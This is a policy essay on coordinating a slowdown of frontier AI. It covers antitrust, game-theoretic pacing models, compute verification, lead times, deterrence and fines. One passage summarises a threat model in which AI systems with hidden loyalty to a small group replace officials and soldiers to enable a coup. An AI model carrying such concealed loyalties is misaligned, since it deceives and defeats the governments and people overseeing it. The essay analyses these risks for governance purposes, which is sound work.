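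The features that make a pause hold are commitment, notification, verification and consequences for breaking it, but in court they would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not be a successful defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Under antitrust law, a developer that slowed down with its rivals might owe three times the damage it caused, while California could fine it at most $1 million for breaking the developer's own safety framework.

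On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the case weakest on whether such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request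 a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The suspicion is reasonable, since a pact to slow down could also protect the leaders' profits. But the companies may not need an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could work this way. A law would then replace the agreement, and the state would again need a penalty strong enough to enforce it.

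### When two companies would slow down without a government

An agreement would need no outside penalty if each company preferred to keep it for as long as the others did. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh worked out when this would be true of two firms that care only about profit.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full-speed race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a full-speed race. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and may become more likely as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

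Until then, a firm with capability A earns profit at the rate

exp(α × A − β × B),

where B is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. The firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less. If both advance together, both earn more.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", λ, a single disaster rate that summarises the danger of racing on from the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

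- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and no lasting agreement to pace is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

Suppose racing raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. These figures are in the same proportions as those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. The regions then meet at disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. If the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, two firms that both start at the threshold can expect the following totals, measured in years of current profit.

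| Disaster rate above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing |

At 3%, either firm can secure at least 4.35 by racing, whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace would not last. At 9%, both firms would do better if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone does not remove the danger, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 3.45 if it races from the start and 3.40 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races. At 12%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

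An agreement could achieve most in the middle region, where each firm need only believe that the other will keep to the agreed pace. Each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement, which is enough to make both comply. In the lowest region, they would need a penalty from outside. The model can show where self-restraint fails but not which sanction would fix it, because it includes no regulator, fine or stop order.

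Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1% and 2% a year. A pause does not remove the danger from models already above the threshold, and the firms lose growth while they wait. With a 9% disaster rate, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 15 months, but would keep racing if it needed longer.

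### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag during which a rival cannot see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the resulting lead. With a ten-month lag and a safety threshold that rises at half the speed of racing, the lead would equal five months of racing.

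The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the yearly disaster rate. On the figures above, it is about five months at a rate of 5.5%, a little over ten months at 6% and about two years at 7%. Pacing can survive any lag if the rate is 10% or more, but not even a very short one if it is below 5%.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress to rivals. This would make evaluators useful even without fines, because rivals would do the punishing. But evaluators would have to tell competitors something about a company's most secret work, and Amodei's plan has them mainly checking commitments and reporting incidents. Antitrust lawyers might also object to competitors exchanging that information.

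The case against penalties depends on the prospect of a decisive win, but the race in the model has no finish. The leading firm earns more than its rival but never wins outright or escapes the rival's response. Both firms in the model also know the disaster rate. A developer that put the rate at 3% would have no reason to keep a pact with one that put it at 12%, and real developers disagree by much more than that.

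### Agreements between states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

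That lead gives the United States some room to slow down alone. If China kept going and every 90-day wait under the proposed speed limit delayed American progress by its full length, two waits would use up a six-month lead. A twelve-month lead would allow six 60-day waits. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself, since the case for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project, which has also published an ambitious international plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", likewise suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

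Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and securing model weights and secret methods. He would also act against "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

The United States could instead offer to relax its controls on chip exports, which China wants, in return for a Chinese commitment to pacing. It could deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China broke the agreement. But it could not easily take back chips already delivered, and the added computing power would make it easier for China to break the agreement later. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls.

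The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes well beyond pacing. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier developer, and to monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think these measures would be technically sufficient today but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

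Actual diplomacy has been much more limited. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop an accident becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

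The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough for risks on this scale. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, and it wants an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would be the nearest thing to a regulator above states, but the United States and China can both veto enforcement by the UN Security Council.

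### A state that expects to win

A company that breaks a pacing law still answers to a government, but a state that breaks a treaty answers only to other states. If that state expects a decisive strategic advantage, it may also expect that other states will be unable to hold it to account. The argument against penalties therefore applies to governments at least as strongly as to companies. A government could even encourage one of its own developers to break the rules it had promised other countries it would enforce.

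The threat to resume racing, which sustains the agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may come too late. Suppose a secret project needs twelve months to reach a decisive advantage, and the rival state discovers it in month eight. The rival is eight months behind with four months left. It can no longer catch up by racing, so it has to slow or stop the secret project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases deterrence on the threat of sabotage. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI could sabotage the rival's project, and knowing this, neither side would seek dominance. Fudenberg and Koh describe both this strategy and the AI Futures Project's plan as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening a rival's data centres.

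Sabotage would delay the offender, as a stop order delays a company, so the threat does not weaken as the prize grows. For example, a secret project might raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If sabotage after discovery would reduce that chance to zero, the threat deters the state when the chance of timely discovery is above about 29%.

The calculation assumes that the other state would carry out its threat. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A government unsure what it had seen might hesitate, or it might attack a project that was within the rules. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. If Chinese leaders expected to lose everything, they might risk war, which would make the advantage less attractive to American leaders as well.

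States also have a reason for restraint besides punishment. A government that believes it would probably lose control of a superintelligent system has little to gain from finishing first, just as a high disaster rate makes pacing stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This makes the treaty easier to keep, but only while both governments hold that belief. A breakthrough in safety research, or an adviser's claim of one, could renew the temptation to race.

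### What verification can detect

Inspectors can verify limits on large training runs more easily than most other promises, because these runs need many specialised chips. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can trace many of them from the factory. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and appear in satellite images.

An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply, would take 30,000 of these chips about three months. The chips and their cooling would draw some 40 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from an intelligence agency that was looking.

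The lower limit in the proposed treaty is much harder to police. A thousand H100s could complete 10^24 operations in about a month, and they would use little enough power to run in an ordinary industrial building. Sixteen H100s would take about five years, which helps to explain why Scher and colleagues set the limit on unmonitored chips so low. Inspectors would have to account for chips that countries bought before the treaty and any that smugglers had since moved.

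Counting chips does not show how they are used. A company could use a permitted data centre to run an existing model that discovers better training methods, without starting a large training run. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less protective over time. Stolen model weights can also be sent across a border without moving any chips.

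Embedded evaluators can see some of what satellites and chip records miss. With access to a company's logs and staff, they could check whether it had used a new model for research during a compulsory wait. They would still have to decide what counted as capability research, since an experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. They also cannot inspect a project that a company or its government has hidden from them.

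In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. A court or regulator can settle disputes among companies, but the United States and China would each have to judge the evidence for themselves, and either might use an ambiguous finding as an excuse to start racing again.

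## Whether the winner really takes all

A company that expects to win outright has little reason to fear a fine, and a state in the same position has little reason to fear its treaty partners. Both expectations depend on a lead that lasts long enough, or grows fast enough, to put the winner out of reach. Sceptics think rivals would probably catch up within months, so the winner would earn extra profit for a while and then become an ordinary company again, which courts can fine.

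### How a lead disappears

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. That belief rests on what Abiri calls the "durable lead assumption", the idea that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead. Supporters point to the cost of the largest data centres, American controls on chip exports, and how hard it would be for customers to switch after building their work around one company's AI.

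Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for these barriers to hold, partly because costs fall. Training a model as capable as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

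Much of the knowledge is also public or hard to keep secret. Of the foundation models released in 2023, 65.7% were open source, up from 44.4% in 2022. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and outsiders soon built many other models from it. That same year, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work. Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Trade secret law can stop them from handing over documents, but not from using their general skill and experience at a new employer.

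The fall in costs shows how cheaply a follower can reach a level the leader has already passed, but it is weaker evidence of how soon a follower could reach the current frontier. Abiri's direct comparisons of leading models are more persuasive on that question. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing power, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Yet on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

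A leader also has to stay ahead of many rivals at once. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of matching the leader within six months, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Real rivals' chances are not independent, since a chip shortage would hold back all the Chinese developers together.

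It can also become harder for followers to learn from leaders. Chinese developers have learned partly by distilling American models, which American companies are now trying to prevent. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### How far ahead the leaders are

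The leading American companies are close together. 祁 (2026), in the Chinese column *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index published by the company Artificial Analysis in early December 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62.

The leading developer also seems to change. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was about three points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI reports that the best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so a three-point lead is about two and a half months of progress.

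China is further behind, but estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing centre, put the lag at about eight months in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which covers tests from April 2026.

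Percentage comparisons have made the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. But in December, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which was 28% below the leader.

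Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one, so the drop reflects the new tests rather than a sudden decline in Chinese models. 祁 thinks these tests may have exposed a difference that older ones missed.

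A gap in test scores can shrink simply because the test has become too easy. Abiri reports that the American lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. By then the best models were close to the maximum score, so even a much better model could not have scored much higher.

### Turning scores into months

A lag in months is more useful for estimating the prize, but it depends on how the researcher matches models released at different times. scaling01 describes this difficulty in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a follower releases a model in month 12 that scores 148, and the leader released models scoring 147 in month 4 and 150 in month 8. Matching the follower's model to the leader's weaker model gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to the stronger one gives four. Drawing a line between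 the leader's two releases gives just under seven. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends and compare them.

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models shows how much the choice matters. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples of the test results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

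The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag rose to six months if an open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The average difference in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore a low estimate of how far open models trail.

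Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its stricter estimate may be too low. First, open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Second, leading companies do not always release their most capable models. CAISI's comparison, like Epoch AI's, covers only public releases.

If an American developer's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and a Chinese rival releases its models without delay, a seven-month lag between their public models is really an 11-month lag. If both hold their models back for four months, the real lag is still seven months. Tests of public models cannot distinguish these cases. They are also least reliable when a developer has the most to hide, because a company that believed it had a decisive system would have good reason not to release it.

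### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, one project would probably complete it before the next had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Either outcome would be possible if it lasted months or a few years.

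Past races give a rough idea of typical leads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. The current leads in AI would fit easily into that range, so the speed of the takeoff matters more to Bostrom's argument than whether a developer is three or seven months ahead.

There is now some evidence about that speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

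This led them to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this term they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. If both happened in the same year, the takeoff would fall in Bostrom's middle range, where a seven-month lead might or might not be enough.

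Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, while one version of their main model gave a median of February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even that model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. The surprise shows that progress can be faster than specialists expect, but it is also a reason for caution about the model's later dates.

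Whether faster research widens a lead depends on who gets the speed-up. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and AI makes its research 1.7 times as fast, while its rival continues at the old speed. After a year the leader will be 11.4 months ahead, measured in progress at the old speed. If the rival gets the same speed-up three months later, when it reaches the level at which the leader got it, it stays three months behind. Amodei described the acceleration as industry-wide, and the close scores of the top three American developers in December suggest that none has yet gained a large lead.

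If AI progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap in capability. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer seven months behind trails by about eight points. At ten times that rate, it would trail by about 82 points, roughly two and a half times the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It would still reach the leader's current level seven months later, but until then it would be competing with a system much more capable than its own.

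Theft could shorten such a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. But running a stolen model takes chips, and a thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, so its automated research would probably be slower.

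### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could also become dominant through economic growth. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. The argument depends on growth accelerating as AI and robots build more AI and robots.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, an early start gives only a fixed proportional advantage. If both grow by 30% a year and one is a year behind, the leader's economy is always 1.3 times as large. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio rises. This would happen if the leader's output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, and a second country followed the same path one year later.

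| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 200 | 160 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 400 | 267 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1,600 | 533 | 3 |

The ratio rises only because the leader is further along a curve that is getting steeper. The follower never slows down or makes a mistake, and the leader takes nothing from the follower.

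No economy could follow this curve for long. Factories take time to build, and land, energy and raw materials would eventually limit growth. Once the leader reached those limits, the follower could catch up. It might also buy or copy the leader's machines and grow faster than the leader had at the same stage. The argument therefore holds only if the acceleration lasts long enough for the leader to secure its position.

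The idea that the winner takes all applies less easily to a company than to a country. A company needs permits, electricity and land from the state it operates in. The US federal government also taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a company that grew a hundredfold would greatly increase the government's revenue too. The company would escape the state only if it could stop paying, which depends more on force or political control than on wealth.

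### What a temporary lead is worth

If a lead brings only money, its value depends on how much extra profit it earns and for how long. If being first is worth $10 billion a month, a six-month lead is worth $60 billion. A violation that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning is then worth $3 billion, and with a 25% chance of detection, a fine of just over $12 billion would deter it.

| How long the advantage lasts | Value of the prize | Gain from the violation | Fine needed |
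|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $60 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 years | $240 billion | $12 billion | $48 billion |
| 10 years | $1.2 trillion | $60 billion | $240 billion |

A $12 billion fine is 2.4% of the value of a $500 billion company. American companies have paid penalties of that size, such as the $16.65 billion Bank of America agreed to pay in 2014 over its sale of mortgage securities. Fines under current AI laws would still be far smaller. Even the EU's fine of 3% of turnover would reach $12 billion only for a company with $400 billion in annual revenue. Fines could deter developers if the winner's advantage is short-lived, but legislators would have to raise them.

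The total depends heavily on how the advantage changes during the six months. If it began at $10 billion a month and doubled every month, it would total $630 billion, and the necessary fine would be $126 billion. Some of the benefit may also outlast the lead. A developer that kept an extra $2 billion a month for five years, because its customers found it inconvenient to leave, would add $120 billion to the original $60 billion, raising the necessary fine to $36 billion.

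Even a small lead can last a long time. A company that stayed three months ahead for ten years would have an advantage for all ten. American models have been only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The argument that the winner's advantage would be brief is therefore more convincing for individual American companies, which seem to overtake one another, than for the United States as a whole.

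Competition limits what even a permanent leader can charge. Abiri reports that between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Once an open model reaches the leader's old level, customers who need nothing better can switch to it, so the leader earns a premium only from those who need the newest capability.

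A shorter lead reduces the value of winning, but it can also make each shortcut more valuable, which weakens the sceptics' case. Skipping a one-month test often decides who finishes first when rivals are a few weeks apart, but rarely does when they are a year apart. If the violation in the six-month example added 20 percentage points to the chance of winning instead of 5, it would be worth $12 billion, and the fine would have to be $48 billion to deter it.

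### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Even a brief military advantage could be decisive if the leader could use it to disarm everyone else. The main obstacle is nuclear retaliation. A government that attacks a nuclear power has to destroy or disable nearly all of that country's nuclear weapons, because even a few remaining ones could destroy cities.

The table shows how demanding this is against 100 weapons, assuming that each has the same independent chance of being destroyed.

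| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

AI could raise the chance of finding each weapon. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes the worry that AI could combine satellite images and other data to track mobile missile launchers. The nuclear and AI experts they spoke to disagreed about whether this would work, partly because an opponent could try to deceive the system. But even the fear of losing its weapons might lead a government to build more of them or prepare to fire them sooner.

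An attacker who disabled the command system might not need to find each weapon. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, considered whether advanced AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to strike back. The calculation in the table would then be misleading, since one successful attack could disable many weapons at once. Nuclear states have prepared for similar attacks. Russia's Perimeter system, for instance, is meant to allow retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders.

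An attacker also could not test such a plan in full before using it. Leaders would have to trust an AI system's prediction that retaliation would fail, even though an error could kill millions of people. New sensors and missile defences would take years to build at today's pace, so a lead of a few months would help little unless AI also sped up manufacturing. A cyberattack needs much less construction, so it is the more plausible way for a short lead to become decisive.

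The measured gap is also large in cyber capability. British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and one test measured whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence published its figure of only 6% for the general gap in the same week. The tests did not involve nuclear command systems, which are much better protected than most software, but they suggest that a general index can understate a military lead.

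The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. Having such weapons gives a government a decisive advantage only if it is willing to use that advantage.

A company would first have to overcome its own state, and nuclear deterrence between countries offers little protection against a coup. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power if AI systems loyal to it replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. A company would have to place those systems in the armed forces or government without anyone discovering their hidden loyalty. This is a narrower route to power than general economic success, and a government can obstruct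 it by inspecting the systems it buys and using more than one supplier.

If the company never gained that kind of control, most of the military value of its lead would go to the state. The company might receive contracts and favourable treatment in return, but a court could still fine it.

### What developers believe about the prize

The evidence that the winner's advantage would be temporary helps deterrence only if developers believe it. A penalty has to outweigh what they expect to gain, even if they are wrong. A founder who mistakenly expects to control the world economy will ignore a fine that would deter someone with a more accurate view.

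A decisive prize can dominate a developer's calculations even if the developer is not confident that winning would bring one. Suppose a developer thinks winning will probably be worth $60 billion but sees some chance that it will be worth $30 trillion. The violation again adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning, and the chance of detection is 25%.

| Chance that the prize is $30 trillion | Average value of winning | Fine needed |
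|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 billion | $12 billion |
| 1% | $359 billion | $72 billion |
| 10% | $3.05 trillion | $611 billion |

At about 8%, the fine would already exceed the value of a $500 billion company. Sceptics therefore have to persuade developers that a decisive prize is very unlikely, not just unlikely, and the available evidence on lead times cannot establish that.

Some leaders have taken the possibility seriously for years. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that one of the organisation's goals was to avoid an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship". He noted Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create one, and warned that a proposed structure for OpenAI might give Musk the same power. The email was private until Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made it public, so it is better evidence of what the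 founders believed than a speech or a submission to the government.

Public statements are more often about the race between countries. OpenAI told the American government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Altman had said a few months earlier that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In China, Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. Abiri argues that companies and officials use this language strategically, to resist regulation. If so, the language may exaggerate what they expect, but a company can also come to believe an argument it repeats often.

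*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. A forecast of when the technology will arrive doesn't imply that one company will keep it to itself. Someone could expect superhuman AI in 2027 and also expect three companies to reach it within the same quarter.

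Beliefs have changed since then, at least about how much developers lose by waiting. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but made sense now. He thought developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported pacing too, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Their support suggests they see danger in winning too fast, though it does not show that they consider the prize small.

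Governments could try to convince developers that winning the race would not bring a decisive advantage. A state could announce that it would take control of any system that threatened its authority, and show that it had the staff and legal powers to do so. Evaluators with access to internal models could tell a developer that its secret lead was smaller than it thought. But the developer might then decide to hurry, because shortcuts are more useful when a rival is close.

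Correcting a mistaken belief may also come too late to stop a project. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its bomb the following July.

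## Whether a penalty changes the outcome when rivals respond

Most of the fine calculations so far hold rivals' behavior fixed. A violation adds 5 percentage points to one company's chance of winning, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. But rivals also choose how careful to be. A penalty that slows one developer might lead the others to ease off, or it might let them pull ahead. A fine that would deter a developer in a careful industry might fail if the developer expected its rivals to cheat.

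Game theorists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

### More teams and more information

Many models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), including the one Bova and colleagues used to study the windfall clause. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level, s, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

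Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε / n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by gambling.

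Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the results of their formulas for a race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. But adding teams or sharing information can sometimes make the race safer. If enmity is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing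 every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden AI models make pacing harder, which seems to conflict with the older model's finding that information can be dangerous. The difference is that teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Evaluators who reveal each company's progress could help enforce a pact, but without a pact they might make the race more reckless.

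The model has no regulator, but a fine is easy to add. Let f be the expected fine for dropping all precautions, as a share of the value of winning safely, with proportionally smaller fines for dropping some. When no team knows any capabilities, the balance becomes

s = μ × (1/n + f) / e.

With the values in the table, no fine is needed with two teams. With five, f must be 0.3, which is an expected fine of $300 billion if winning is worth $1 trillion. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine itself would have to be $1.2 trillion. In this model, a fine can still work when there are more rivals, but it has to be larger. Halving enmity would cut the expected fine for five teams from $300 billion to $50 billion, which supports the case for shrinking the difference between winning and losing.

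### When developers speed up to offset a rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers who choose their speed instead of their safety. Each of three developers decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three own.

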